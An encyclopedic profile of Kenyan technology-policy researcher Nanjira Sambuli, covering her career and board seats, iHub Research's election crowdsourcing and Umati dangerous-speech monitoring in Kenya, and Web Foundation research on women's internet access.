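# Nanjira Sambuli: career and work in technology policy

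## Career, posts and board seats

Nanjira Sambuli is a Kenyan researcher and policy analyst who studies how digital technology affects government, the media and the position of women, especially in Africa. She has worked for a technology centre in Nairobi, an international advocacy group and an American think tank, and has served on United Nations panels and the boards of several non-profits. Her career is relevant to an old complaint that a few rich countries, and the companies based there, decide technology policy for everyone else. The complaint extends to the charities and expert panels that try to act as a check on them. *Six new board members and one departure*, a September 2016 notice from the British civic-technology charity mySociety, announced Sambuli as a trustee and said the charity's boards were gaining their first member from outside the United Kingdom. Such seats vary considerably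 in how much power they carry, however, and several that biographies still list for Sambuli have ended.

### Employment

According to her entry in The Org, an online staff directory, Nanjira Sambuli holds a bachelor's degree in actuarial science from the University of Nairobi and a master's degree in contemporary diplomacy from the University of Malta. For her master's, she specialised in internet governance, the rules and institutions that determine how the internet runs and who has a say in it.

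Early in her career, Sambuli worked as a new-media strategist, helping organisations run online campaigns. re:publica's *Nanjira Sambuli*, a speaker biography for a 2016 Berlin conference on digital society, lists four: the United Nations environment programme UNEP, the UN cities agency UN-Habitat, and the campaigns Africans Act 4 Africa and Global Power Shift. She also edited a collection of essays, *Innovative Africa: The New Face of Africa*.

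Around 2013 Sambuli joined the research department of iHub, a technology innovation centre in Nairobi where programmers and startup founders work and meet. By the time she left in 2016, she was research lead, in charge of the department's work on governance and technology. That work included the 3Vs framework, a guide to judging election reports sent in by the public, and Umati, which monitored dangerous speech online. She also worked on a study of technology and governance in Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania.

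iHub Research ran Umati together with Ushahidi, a Kenyan-founded non-profit that makes open-source software for collecting and mapping reports from the public. Ushahidi has its legal seat in Florida and its headquarters in Nairobi, and a board of directors oversees it. Sambuli's connection with Ushahidi is easy to mistake for a place on that board. None of the biographies that her employers, funders and conference hosts have published lists one, although several of them go into minor advisory roles in some detail. The documented tie is the joint project.

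In 2016 Sambuli moved to the World Wide Web Foundation as Digital Equality Advocacy Manager. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, had set up the foundation to campaign for a web that everyone could use. It had no control over networks or prices, so it depended on research and on persuading governments to act. By 2018, when she spoke at re:publica's conference in Accra, she was Senior Policy Manager and led the foundation's digital equality work, focusing on its Women's Rights Online programme. She left in 2020, according to Governing Health Futures 2030's *Nanjira Sambuli*, the fullest dated list of her posts.

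Sambuli is affiliated with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. She became a fellow in its technology and international affairs programme in July 2021. By November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment's *Nanjira Sambuli* listed her as a nonresident scholar, a title think tanks generally give to people who write under the institution's name without working from its offices. Her work for the Carnegie Endowment has covered subjects including digital financial inclusion, cybersecurity and elections.

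### Board and advisory seats

Most of Sambuli's other roles are part-time seats on the boards of organisations that other people run. How much power a seat carries depends on its legal form. The trustees of an English charity have final responsibility for it. Together they approve its strategy and budget, appoint its chief executive and answer to the regulator if money is lost or misused. A trustee can therefore help to stop a project or change the organisation's direction, but only if a majority of the trustees agree. An adviser has no vote, and management can reject the advice.

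mySociety is a civic technology organisation that builds websites to help people follow what politicians do and request information from public bodies. Its best-known services were for people in Britain. In 2016 it consisted of a parent charity, UK Citizens Online Democracy, and a commercial company, mySociety Ltd, each with its own board. Sambuli joined the charity's governing board as one of seven trustees, and Governing Health Futures 2030 dates her trusteeship to 2016–19.

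Sambuli was on the board of The New Humanitarian, formerly IRIN News, by January 2020. It is a non-profit newsroom that reports on wars, disasters and displacement. Newsroom directors normally oversee finances and leadership and leave the choice of stories to the editors. It is unclear whether she is still on the board. The Carnegie Endowment mentions the seat in the present tense, but an undated biography in MIT Sloan Management Review leaves it out while including her other two board seats of the period.

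**Development data.** One of those two seats was at Development Gateway, which helps governments and other decision-makers collect data and use it in planning and policy. Powell and Fung (2020), in *Introducing Our Newest DG Board Members*, announced the appointment on 27 January 2020 and described the board's job as helping define the scope of the organisation's work and keeping it in line with its mission and strategic plan. The directors are volunteers. Sambuli said at the time that she was drawn to the organisation's support for institutions, "especially governments", and linked it to her own work on digital equality. Three directors left as she arrived, including Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the former Nigerian finance minister who later led the World Trade Organization.

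Development Gateway later became a venture of IREX, an American non-profit that works in international development and education. Development Gateway's *Announcing a New Board Chair & Six New Board Members* still gave directors the task of setting strategic direction. But IREX had its own people on the board, including the chair, so independent directors such as Sambuli shared that task with representatives of a much larger partner. Sambuli appears to have since left the board. Development Gateway's *DG Board of Directors* listed her in November 2025 but no longer did by March 2026. The Carnegie Endowment still listed her as a member in November 2026, so the other roles it lists as current may also be out of date.

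That caution applies to the Digital Impact Alliance, where the Carnegie Endowment also lists her as a board member. The alliance, founded in 2014, advises governments and funders on the use of data and digital systems. Its staff helped to draft a national digital development policy in Sierra Leone, and it was an official knowledge partner to India during that country's G20 presidency in 2023. A director there helps to oversee an organisation with direct access to ministries, but staff and the governments concerned produce the policies, and a board seat is not evidence that Sambuli contributed to any of them.

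**Health.** Transform Health is a coalition, active since 2019, that promotes digital technology and better use of data to achieve universal health coverage, meaning that everyone can get health care without financial hardship. Biographies differ on Sambuli's title there. Governing Health Futures 2030 calls her "President and Co-Chair", but the coalition's annual report for 2022 (Transform Health, 2024) lists Christoph Benn, who took office in 2021, as president and Sambuli as vice president. Both sign as chairs of the executive committee. The coalition's own report is the better source, and "co-chair" fits both accounts.

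Sambuli's post at Transform Health carried more formal power than most of her others, because the executive committee functions as the board of directors and the executive director reports to it. But a separate group of partner organisations, the Governance and Strategy Circle, sets overall strategy, and a secretariat handles daily business.

During her time as vice president, the coalition published principles on the governance of health data, covering who may collect and share it and how to protect the people it describes. More than 200 contributors from over 130 organisations worked on the principles for 18 months. Transform Health then lobbied for the World Health Organization to build a global framework on them, and reported that Kenya's draft framework for health data drew heavily on the text. Sambuli and Benn signed the foreword to the annual report, where they argued that new tools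 would not be enough without the right laws, funding and political backing. Sambuli had left the executive committee by March 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment now describes her vice presidency as a past post.

Sambuli was also a commissioner on Governing Health Futures 2030, a role that has since ended. The medical journal *The Lancet* and the *Financial Times* convened the commission to study how digital technology was changing health. Commissioners deliberate and sign recommendations, which are not binding. Dykki Settle, a member of the Transform Health coalition's executive committee, was a commissioner as well. Such overlaps are common in this field, so a long list of seats is a poor measure of how many separate institutions a person has reached.

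**Artificial intelligence.** Both of Sambuli's long-standing roles in AI organisations were advisory. The first was with the *Artificial Intelligence & Equality Initiative*, a programme of meetings, podcasts and publications on how AI makes societies more or less equal. The Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, in New York, ran the initiative from 2019 to 2024 and now lists its advisers under "Former Members". The Carnegie Endowment, a separate institution also founded by Andrew Carnegie, says that Sambuli "advises" the initiative, but this is out of date.

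The second is the Alliance for Inclusive Algorithms (A+ Alliance), a feminist coalition concerned with bias in automated decisions. The Carnegie Endowment lists her as a current adviser. *Nanjira Sambuli*, an entry in the coalition's global directory, describes her as a specialist in technology policy and governance and gives her aim as "establishing baselines for digital equality". The entry confirms a connection with the alliance but does not mention an advisory post.

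Sambuli has served on several other panels and advisory groups, some for only a year or two. An older Carnegie Council biography includes two that are no longer on the Carnegie Endowment's list.

| Body | Role | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SumOfUs, a group that campaigns against corporate abuses | Africa advisory board | 2016; end date unclear | mySociety |
| Media Policy Research Centre, Kenya | Board member | 2016; end date unclear | mySociety |
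| UN High-Level Panel for Women's Economic Empowerment | Deputy | 2016–17 | Governing Health Futures 2030 |
| Digital Advisory Panel of DFID, then Britain's aid ministry | Member | 2017–19 | Governing Health Futures 2030 |
| UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation | Panel member | 2018–19 | Governing Health Futures 2030 |
| World Economic Forum, projects on civil society and social justice | Adviser | Probably past | Carnegie Council |
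| Goethe-Institut, *Latitude* project on colonial power relations | Advisory board | Probably past | Carnegie Council |
| Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator, a foundation that studies coming technologies | Diplomacy moderator | Current in November 2026 | Carnegie Endowment |
| UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development | Gender Advisory Board | Current in November 2026 | Carnegie Endowment |

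mySociety wrote in 2016 that Sambuli sat on the women's empowerment panel, but later biographies agree that she was a deputy, supporting a full member. She was a full member of the digital cooperation panel. The Carnegie Endowment is the only source for her seat on the Gender Advisory Board.

### Campaigning and recognition

In Kenya, Sambuli co-organised #SayNoToManels, a campaign against all-male discussion panels that later gained a following abroad. She also helped organise two Africa Summits on Women and Girls in Technology. The Ford Foundation describes both efforts in *Nanjira Sambuli*, its profile of her as a Ford Global Fellow. The fellowship is the American foundation's programme for people who work against inequality. *New African* magazine named her one of its 100 most influential Africans in 2016, and the BBC included her in its 100 Women list in 2019.

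## Two election-monitoring projects at iHub Research, 2013–2016

Kenyans voted peacefully in the presidential election of 27 December 2007. Three days later, amid allegations of rigging, the incumbent, Mwai Kibaki, abruptly took the oath of office. The government ordered television stations to stop live broadcasts, and violence broke out in many parts of the country. In *Countering Dangerous Speech to Prevent Mass Violence During Kenya's 2013 Elections* (2014), Susan Benesch, who founded the Dangerous Speech Project, puts the toll at more than 1,000 dead and over half a million driven from their homes. She describes months of ethnic hostility beforehand in speeches, leaflets, radio programmes and text messages. Some Kalenjin politicians, for example, called their Kikuyu neighbours "grass" to be cut.

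Kenya held a presidential election on 4 March 2013, and many Kenyans feared a repeat of the violence that followed the 2007 vote. Around the election, iHub Research's 3Vs project examined whether information from the public could show what was happening on the ground, while its Umati project looked for online posts that might help start violence.

### The 3Vs framework

Crowdsourcing means collecting information from many members of the public, either through an open call or by sifting through what they already post online. A voter with a phone can report a fight at a polling station long before a journalist gets there, but a party activist can also report a made-up fight to keep the other side's voters at home. iHub Research's *Viability, verification, validity* (2013) reports a test of the common assumption that crowdsourcing captures more of what happens on the ground than traditional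 media do.

The project also produced a practical guide, *The 3 Vs Crowdsourcing Framework for Elections*, published in August 2013. It is built around viability (whether crowdsourcing can work in a given place), verification (how to check reports) and validity (how well the reports reflect events). Sambuli is listed first of four authors, followed by Angela Crandall, Patrick Costello and Chris Orwa, but the credits do not show who wrote which part. Eleanor Marchant edited the guide, Anahi Ayala and Patrick Meier advised, and Canada's International Development Research Centre paid for it.

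A user of the guide starts with the purpose. Someone looking for leads for a news story can use unconfirmed reports, but someone sending help needs confirmed ones quickly, and anyone who wants to know what voters in general are experiencing needs a representative sample. The user then considers the risks: whether people censor themselves online, whether contributors could be arrested or tortured because the state intercepts messages, and whether parties might plant false reports. The remaining questions are about who has a phone or an internet connection, which languages they use and whether they can read. Cost matters too, since rural Kenyans may prefer text messages to social media because texting is cheap and simple. The guide has no scoring system or minimum levels, so two users could give the same answers and reach different conclusions.

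The authors describe four methods. Open crowdsourcing is a public call that anyone can answer. It can be cheap, particularly with free software such as Ushahidi's, and can produce a lot of material. But respondents may differ greatly from the electorate, and volunteers may struggle to check reports as fast as they arrive.

Closed crowdsourcing limits who can report. Organisers may choose sites by random sampling and train a reporter at each one, which gives a more representative picture and a relationship with every contributor. But the organisers then know who the contributors are, which is a serious risk where armed groups or the police might want the list. Alternatively, a few trusted people invite others they trust, who invite others in turn. Recruiters check the reports of the people they brought in and are penalised if a false one gets through. These reports are likely to be more reliable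 than those from an open call, but the contributors are still unlikely to be representative.

Data mining doesn't require a call for reports, because software collects and filters what people have already posted. It can find events that nobody reported elsewhere, but it also picks up a lot of irrelevant material. Where few people are online, or where reporting could lead to prison or violence, the paper suggests offline crowdsourcing, such as events at which organisers collect information face to face.

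### Testing the framework on the 2013 election

For its case study, the team compared four sources. It used DataSift, a commercial tool, to collect 2.6 million tweets containing election keywords, hashtags, usernames and place names. The collection covered the period from 3 March, the day before the vote, to 9 April, when the new president took office. Judging by users' locations, 1.8 million of the tweets came from Kenya. The team also searched 15 Kenyan and international news sites and interviewed 85 people in three places where the other sources had picked up incidents.

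The fourth source was Uchaguzi, an election-reporting platform built on Ushahidi's software. Most reports came by text message, though people could also use a web form, email or social media. Volunteers translated the reports, sorted them and worked out their locations, and monitors from a partner organisation, CRECO, checked events on the ground. This took time, so Uchaguzi's information was available in near real time at best.

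The tweets needed much heavier filtering. The researchers wanted only newsworthy ones, which had to describe an incident connected with the poll and be something someone could act on. *Viability, Verification, Validity* (Okune, Mak'Anyengo and colleagues, 2018), a retrospective on the project, describes the use of machine learning on the tweets as iHub Research's first venture into data science. In such filtering, a program typically learns from examples that people have labelled and then sorts the rest.

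Sambuli and colleagues rated mined tweets as inaccurate at first but potentially very accurate after spam filtering. That seems generous, because spam filtering checks whether a tweet is relevant, not whether it is true. iHub Research's *Umati* (2013) gives an example from unrest in Mombasa, when it took a photograph of an undamaged church to refute inflammatory tweets claiming that it was burning. Sambuli and colleagues also mined the tweets over three weeks after collecting the full set, so the case study did not test whether tweets could guide an emergency response.

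The authors concluded that crowdsourcing was viable in Kenya because of the spread of mobile phones, relatively free speech and a culture of speaking out, even when the traditional media censored themselves. Their own figures gave reason for caution, since internet penetration was 41.1 per cent, leaving most Kenyans offline, and Facebook's monthly users amounted to about 5 per cent of the population. Mobile penetration of 78 per cent gave stronger support, but it favoured a text-message service such as Uchaguzi over the mining of Twitter. The authors also reasoned that crowdsourcing was viable because the public was generating information about the election, but the people doing so may not have been representative of the country.

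Later research suggests that text messaging did not remove the bias in Uchaguzi's reports. Researchers at the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, and the University of Sussex compared Uchaguzi's 2013 reports with media reports of violence, and the institute published the results in *Using digital technology to monitor violence in Kenya's elections* (2017). Media reports covered 34 of Kenya's 47 counties. Uchaguzi's reports came from 28 counties, with 40.1 per cent from Nairobi, and clustered in richer and more densely populated areas. They peaked in the run-up to the vote and on election day, while media coverage continued more steadily afterwards.

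Twitter reports were similarly skewed towards urban areas at the 2017 election. The Institute of Development Studies' *Using social media for monitoring violence in Kenya's elections* (2017) found in an early analysis that 63 per cent of Twitter reports concerned urban areas, compared with 53 per cent of reports in traditional media. Twitter reports were also faster, with an average delay of 1.4 days, compared with 3.5 days for traditional media.

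Later work found a narrower speed advantage for Twitter. *Comparing 'New' and 'Old' Media for Violence Monitoring and Crisis Response* (Dowd, Justino and colleagues, 2018) examined both the August election and the October rerun. ACLED, the conflict-data organisation that supplied the media records, summarised the journal version in *Comparing 'New' and 'Old' Media Crisis Monitoring in Kenya's Unprecedented Elections* (2020). The summary reports that traditional media were faster overall and that Twitter was faster only immediately around the elections.

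None of these comparisons had a complete list of real incidents to measure against, and newspapers miss incidents too. Still, whether crowdsourcing is "viable" depends heavily on its use. In 2013 a newsroom could have used crowdsourced reports to learn quickly about trouble in Nairobi, but an aid agency using the same reports to decide which counties needed help might have overlooked poorer ones.

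### How Umati scored dangerous speech

The Umati team first had to define the speech it would monitor. Kenya's National Cohesion and Integration Act of 2008 made it an offence to stir up ethnic hatred but left out hatred based on religion or gender. The 2010 constitution denied protection to hate speech without defining it. The team therefore borrowed the narrower concept of dangerous speech, or speech with "a special potential to catalyse violence", from Benesch, who advised the project. The team treated dangerous speech as a subset of hate speech.

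Benesch's test has five criteria: the speaker's influence over the audience; the audience's susceptibility, for instance because it is already frightened; the content of the speech; the social and historical context; and how the speech is spread, including the language used. The test does not consider the speaker's intent. iHub Research explained that intent matters for prosecution, whereas Umati aimed to prevent violence by mobilising civil society.

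Benesch identified three common warning signs, or hallmarks, in the content of speech. A speaker may compare people to animals or vermin, suggest that they are about to attack the audience, or suggest that they are spoiling the purity of the speaker's group. Context can turn an ordinary word into an insult. *Madoadoa* means "spots" in Swahili, but Kenyan speakers had used it to dehumanise people from other ethnic groups.

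Monitoring began in September 2012 with five people. Four represented Kenya's largest ethnic groups, and the fifth covered Swahili and Sheng, a slang that mixes Swahili with English. A monitor from the Somali community joined in February 2013. The monitors spent eight hours a day reading Facebook pages, tweets, blogs, forums and comments under news stories, and copying suspect statements into an online form. A statement qualified if it targeted a group, or a person as a member of one, and contained either a hallmark of dangerous speech or a call to harmful action. Insults to a politician as an individual did not count. The team forwarded calls for help and extremely dangerous statements to Uchaguzi, which could pass distress calls to the police.

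iHub Research's *Building an Intelligent Umati Monitor* (2015) explains the scoring. Each statement received two scores from 1 to 3. The first, M, measured how inflammatory the content was. A call to discriminate scored 1 or 2, a call to riot or loot scored 2 or 3, and a call to beat, kill or forcibly evict always scored 3. So did a suggestion that another group posed a serious threat or was spoiling the audience's purity. The second score, N, measured the speaker's influence. Monitors estimated it from who the speaker was, who was likely to act on the statement and how much visible response it received.

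The two scores together determined whether a statement was classed as offensive, moderately dangerous or extremely dangerous. iHub Research said the scores covered only three of Benesch's five criteria, leaving the audience's susceptibility and the means of dissemination out of the final classification.

Suppose an anonymous commenter with no following urges readers to kill members of a certain tribe. The call to kill gives M = 3, and the commenter's lack of influence gives N = 1. Under the sorting formula in the 2015 report, the comment is extremely dangerous. But a diagram of the process in the same report swaps M and N, which makes the comment only moderately dangerous. The two versions give different ratings for four of the nine possible combinations of M and N.

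| Content (M) | Speaker's influence (N) | Group under the formula | Group under the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Offensive | Moderately dangerous |
| 1 | 3 | Moderately dangerous | Extremely dangerous |
| 2 | 1 | Moderately dangerous | Offensive |
| 3 | 1 | Extremely dangerous | Moderately dangerous |

The formula gives more weight to violent content, while the diagram gives more weight to influence. The formula is probably the intended version, since it follows the explanation of the scores and the diagram omits one combination. But it is hard to be sure which rule the monitors applied in 2013. That year's interim report put some very inflammatory statements in the middle group because their speakers had only moderate influence, which neither version seems to allow.

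### What the monitors found

The monitors collected over 7,000 statements in eight months, according to iHub Research. One in four was a call to kill, beat or forcibly evict people because of the group they belonged to. The disputed sorting rule does not affect that figure. About 90 per cent came from Facebook and 3 per cent from Twitter.

Earlier accounts give a different total. Both Benesch and Kaberia (2013), in *Too Little Action on Hate Speech*, put the number of statements at 5,683. Benesch gives Facebook's share as more than 83 per cent and Twitter's as under 5 per cent. The 2015 report does not explain the change, but both sets of figures show the one-in-four proportion and the wide gap between the platforms.

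Kagonya Awori, who led the project during the election, called one possible cause of that gap "KOT cuffing", after Kenyans on Twitter. Users publicly ridiculed people who posted unacceptable tweets until they retracted them or even closed their accounts. Benesch noted another difference, that Twitter users expect a wide audience while Facebook users often believe they are among friends, but she doubted that this could explain the whole gap. The monitoring method may also have contributed, because the monitors searched selected pages and used different tools for each platform. The percentages therefore describe Umati's collection and are not a reliable estimate for the Kenyan internet.

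Benesch reports that 94 per cent of the people who posted hateful or dangerous speech used their own names or pseudonyms. Umati counted both as "identifiable" because its monitors had trouble telling real names from false ones, so the figure does not show that people were willing to be traced.

In May 2013 the team also ran a small exploratory survey and found that the public's idea of hate speech was much broader than Umati's definition. Respondents counted personal insults, propaganda and negative comments about politicians. An open call for examples could therefore have brought in a lot of ordinary political abuse, which is a good reason to use trained monitors.

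The election was largely peaceful. The only serious violence was a pair of separatist attacks on the coast the night before voting, in which at least 13 people died. Kaberia found no reports of violence known to have started on social media. iHub Research concluded that online hate speech could reveal social tensions but could not predict violence on its own.

Umati was only one possible reason for the peace. Broadcasters, churches and businesses had put out many peace messages, and journalists had played down alarming stories. The International Criminal Court was also prosecuting Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, who won the election as running mates, over the earlier violence. Benesch, despite her close involvement in the project, judged it impossible to measure each effort's contribution accurately.

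At the time, it was unclear whether dangerous speech was rising or falling. About two weeks before the vote, iHub Research reported a probable decline in extremely dangerous speech between November and January, but cautioned that it needed February's data. Benesch writes that monitors saw inflammatory speech increase in volume and virulence in January. The increase prompted Nipe Ukweli ("Give me truth"), a campaign against false rumours. ITWeb Africa's *Kenya's online hate speech 'spiked' before March elections* later reported, based on an Umati study, that hate speech had risen just before the vote. These accounts may be based on different measures, but the project needed clearer evidence of the trend to detect danger early, as it hoped to do.

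### Sambuli's phase: automation

Awori led Umati's first phase, from September 2012 to May 2013. Sambuli led the second, which began in July 2013, so the election monitoring and its findings were mainly the work of Awori's team. Awori stayed on as an adviser and wrote the 2015 report. Its credits list Sambuli as a contributor and as Umati lead, alongside Sidney Ochieng' and Chris Orwa, the project's programmers and data analysts.

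Under Sambuli, the team tried to turn an election exercise into a tool that could run continuously and in other countries. In The Umati Project (2013), the team also widened the subject matter to include online discussion of the International Criminal Court trials and of devolution, the transfer of powers to Kenya's counties.

Manual monitoring had been slow, costly and unpleasant. Monitors used four or five programs to record a single statement. The team had to replace or retrain them after three to five months, and offered them free counselling because of what they were reading.

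By July 2015 the first and last stages of the automated version worked. A tool called the Trawler collected posts from Facebook, Twitter and Disqus, a comment system for websites. Other software stored the material and tracked the general mood on Twitter after events such as the attack on the town of Mpeketoni. The difficult stages in between were unfinished. The Sieve, which searched for potentially discriminatory words, needed to be more accurate. The Tagger, meant to help fill in the monitors' form, could only label Twitter data true or false. The Bucket, which would apply the sorting formula, was also incomplete. iHub Research hoped to finish by the end of the year, when the project's MacArthur Foundation funding was due to end.

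The team always planned for people to make the final decisions. A speaker can attack a group without using hostile words, and recognising the attack takes knowledge of local history. Benesch similarly recommended using software for a broad search and people for close reading.

People also made mistakes. The team found several calls for forcible eviction classified as merely offensive, which neither version of the sorting rule permits, and had to review the data again. iHub Research admitted to "a large margin of error" in applying the method. Software could have avoided misclassifying the eviction calls, because a fixed rule always gives such calls the highest content score. Judging a speaker's influence is harder to automate, and a program trained on inconsistent labels is likely to reproduce the inconsistency.

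### Use abroad and lessons

By mid-2015 the project was running in Nigeria with CITAD, a local technology and development centre whose staff worked on peacebuilding. Monitors had also used the method to follow online discussion of Ethiopia's 2015 elections. In an essay for DW Akademie, the media-development arm of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, Sambuli writes that iHub had supported similar projects in Myanmar and South Sudan. iHub published its code, but projects in new countries still needed their own monitors and an understanding of which words were dangerous there. The method's spread shows that there was demand for it, but not that its scores were accurate elsewhere.

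In the essay, Sambuli mainly argued that people should study online hatred before removing it. She thought such posts often grew out of prejudices formed offline, so deleting them could destroy useful evidence while leaving the grievance in place. Her example was Germany, where the government had enlisted social media companies to take down flagged content. She also argued for recording the replies to hateful posts. Some users ridiculed the speaker, some flooded the discussion with positive messages, and others used satire to hijack the original message. Researchers who collected only the hateful posts would miss these attempts to contain the hatred.

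Delaying removal is easier to justify for a post that repeats an ugly stereotype than for one that calls for killing people in a named town. Umati itself passed on urgent material, and a platform can keep a copy of a post for researchers after taking it down. Sambuli accepted removal as "one possible measure", but she worried that governments and companies would use it without first letting anyone else, such as groups working on freedom of expression, assess the content.

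## Digital equality at the Web Foundation and the United Nations, 2016–2020

Sambuli joined the World Wide Web Foundation in 2016. Umati's monitors could study only people who were already online, but at the foundation she worked on who got online and why women so often did not. She called the goal digital equality. In a 2019 World Economic Forum interview, *What is digital equality?*, she defined it loosely as "equality in the digital age" and said it remained a mirage for many people. She objected to a "build it and they will come" attitude among planners and investors, who assumed that people would connect once networks and devices were on the market.

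### Counting women online

The foundation's evidence came largely from Women's Rights Online. OpenGlobalRights' *Why policymakers need to tackle the digital gender gap* describes it as a network of women's rights and digital rights groups in Africa, Southeast Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean. In 2015 the network surveyed people in poor neighbourhoods in ten cities. IT for Change, which covered New Delhi, gives the sample in its *India Country Report* as about 1,000 people per city, 750 women and 250 men.

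Interviewers went door to door and asked specifically about services such as Facebook, because some people who use Facebook do not realise that they are using the internet. The foundation chose cities partly because they had mobile coverage, so that lack of signal would not explain why people were offline. Egypt's data arrived late, and the Web Foundation's global report, *Women's Rights Online* (2015), covers the other nine cities, where 37 per cent of women and 59 per cent of men used the internet.

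The foundation calculated each city's gap by subtracting the percentage of women online from the percentage of men online, then dividing the result by the percentage of women online. For Nairobi, that is (57 − 20) ÷ 20, or 185 per cent. A negative figure means that a higher percentage of women than men were online.

| City | Women online | Men online | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kampala | 21% | 61% | 190% |
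| Nairobi | 20% | 57% | 185% |
| Lagos | 36% | 66% | 83% |
| Maputo | 33% | 59% | 79% |
| Jakarta | 31% | 50% | 61% |
| Yaoundé | 36% | 45% | 25% |
| Bogotá | 71% | 76% | 7% |
| Manila | 46% | 42% | −9% |
| New Delhi | 47% | 43% | −9% |

The foundation published a figure of 67 per cent for Jakarta, but its own percentages give 61 per cent. The formula also produces large numbers wherever few women are online. Nairobi's 185 per cent means that men were almost three times as likely as women to use the internet, which is the same as women being 65 per cent less likely than men to use it.

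By the same calculation, women across the nine cities were 37 per cent less likely than men to be online. The foundation's headline figure, which allowed for differences such as education and household income, was about 50 per cent. This is puzzling, because allowing for education would normally shrink a gap that unequal education helps to cause. Perhaps the foundation compared odds, meaning the number of people online for each person offline. Women's odds were 59 per cent lower than men's before any adjustment, so an adjusted gap of about 50 per cent would make sense.

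In *3 'analogue' factors that affect the future of tech and work* (2017), Sambuli correctly tied the 50 per cent figure to poor urban communities, but in *A healthy internet is an equal internet* (2017) she applied it to women in general. The worldwide gap was far smaller. The Web Foundation's *Amplifying Women's Voices in Technology Policy* (2017) cites estimates from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, of 11 per cent in 2013 and 12 per cent in 2016.

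### Why women were offline

In the survey, education and age were the factors most strongly linked to internet use. Among people with tertiary education, 83 per cent of men and 78 per cent of women were online, compared with 19 per cent of men and 2 per cent of women with no formal schooling. After adjusting for income, women with at least some secondary education were six times as likely to use the internet as women with less schooling. Families that keep daughters in school may differ in other ways too, so extra schooling alone would not necessarily increase women's internet use by as much.

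The Web Foundation's *Connecting the Next Billion* (2017) reported that 34 per cent of non-users said they were offline because they did not know how to use the internet, while 16 per cent blamed the cost and only 4 per cent mentioned infrastructure. The infrastructure figure was low partly because the cities chosen had good coverage, and people in rural areas would probably have answered differently.

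Sambuli named patriarchal attitudes, education and income as causes that predate digital technology. The survey's evidence is stronger for education and income than for attitudes. About three in ten men and two in ten women agreed with statements that men should control the internet. Yet in New Delhi and Manila, where nearly two-thirds of men thought women should not use the internet in public places, women were slightly more likely than men to be online. Very few women anywhere said they stayed offline because someone forbade it. Sambuli acknowledged that such attitudes are hard to measure and wanted more research on them. These attitudes may do more to limit what women say and read online than to keep them offline.

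Harassment was one reason for thinking so. According to the foundation's press release *New report* (2015), over six in ten internet users aged 18 to 24, women and men combined, said they had suffered abuse online. Women were 52 per cent less likely than men to express controversial views online, after adjustment for other differences. The survey could not establish how much of this gap was due to fear of abuse.

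### Grading governments

The foundation could not grade a whole country's policies from a survey of poor districts in one city, so in September 2016 it published scorecards for ten countries, six of them in Africa. It marked each government out of ten in five areas, based on 14 indicators. The Web Foundation's *Five barriers to women's online empowerment* (2016) reports average marks of 5 for affordability, 4 for relevant content and services, and 3 each for access and empowerment, digital skills, and online safety.

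The Web Foundation's *Women's Rights Online Report Card Philippines* (2016), for example, gave the country 7 for safety because it had laws for victims of online violence, trained police officers and a strong data privacy law. It scored 5 for skills because the government ran training centres but 79 per cent of public schools had no internet connection. It also scored 4 for access, 6 for affordability and 4 for content. The average was 5.2, and the foundation gave an overall score of 50 per cent.

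Egypt, Ghana and Kenya all scored 30 per cent overall, but Egypt received 6 for affordability and 1 for safety, while Ghana received 5 for safety and 1 for skills. The Egyptian and Ghanaian governments needed quite different advice, and the five separate marks were more useful for this than the total.

Each scorecard came with an action plan. The requests common to all of them went under the acronym REACT, for rights, education, access, content and targets. Sambuli, in *Research and Policy Advocacy Tools for Women's Rights Online*, the slides for a talk at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in December 2016, set them out:

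- On price, a gigabyte of mobile data should cost no more than 2 per cent of average monthly income. Governments should also expand free public access and consider a free or subsidised data allowance aimed at women.
- On skills, schools should teach basic digital literacy at every level, and women running very small businesses should get training.
- On safety, the law should protect privacy and rights online, and police and judges should have the training and money to deal with online violence.

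The remaining requests were for useful material in local languages and for targets with budgets attached. The price target was far from being met. A gigabyte of data cost more than 6 per cent of average monthly income in Kenya and more than 22 per cent in Uganda. Because the target uses average income, a country could meet it while data remained too expensive for the women in the survey, only about half of whom were earning anything.

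### Sambuli's part in the work

Ingrid Brudvig wrote the 2015 survey before Sambuli joined the foundation. Sambuli's job was advocacy, and much of it involved presenting the network's findings to officials and other campaigners. Dickinson (2016) reported in *Research and policy advocacy tools for #womensrightsonline* that Sambuli presented the survey at the Internet Governance Forum and encouraged people to run their own with the foundation's scorecard toolkit.

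The first scorecards appeared in the year Sambuli arrived. According to the Web Foundation's *Women's Rights Online Digital Gender Gap Audit Scorecards* (2022), the series continued with Côte d'Ivoire, Mexico and Paraguay in 2017, Costa Rica and Senegal in 2018, and Myanmar in 2019. Four more followed in 2020, the year she left. She led advocacy for the programme in these years, which does not in itself mean that she produced the scores.

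She argued in her own articles that governments had caused the gap and could close it. In *A healthy internet is an equal internet*, she called it "fundamentally" a result of policy failure. She cited Costa Rica as an example of better policy. It helped poor households buy a computer and a fixed internet connection, and women headed about 95 per cent of the households that qualified. The subsidy reached women, though it was not reserved for them, because it went to the households for which getting online cost the most relative to income.

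In *Kenya's digital revolution continues to exclude women*, a column for the Kenyan newspaper Nation, Sambuli contrasted an official internet penetration rate of 87.2 per cent with the 20 per cent of women in Nairobi's slums who were online. She welcomed a government plan for innovation hubs with free internet in all 290 constituencies, but asked whether women could reach the hubs safely and whether the opening hours would suit women with work to do at home.

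Money was available for such schemes. Many African governments have funds, financed by contributions from telecoms companies, for connecting people the market doesn't serve. Sambuli (2018), in *Africa's offline gender gap is getting repeated online*, reported the foundation's estimate that US$408 million was unspent. Only Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria, Rwanda and Uganda had spent everything they had collected, and poor record-keeping made it hard to confirm what they had spent it on. No fund had a programme dedicated to women and girls.

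Sambuli wrote that the unused money could bring six million women online, which works out at $68 each. She also wrote that spending half of it on women's access and use could close Africa's gender gap in 12 years, half the time it would otherwise take. Half the money would connect only three million women at that rate, so the second estimate must assume continuing payments or wider effects. The simpler complaint, that governments had raised money to connect people and left it unspent, does not depend on either projection.

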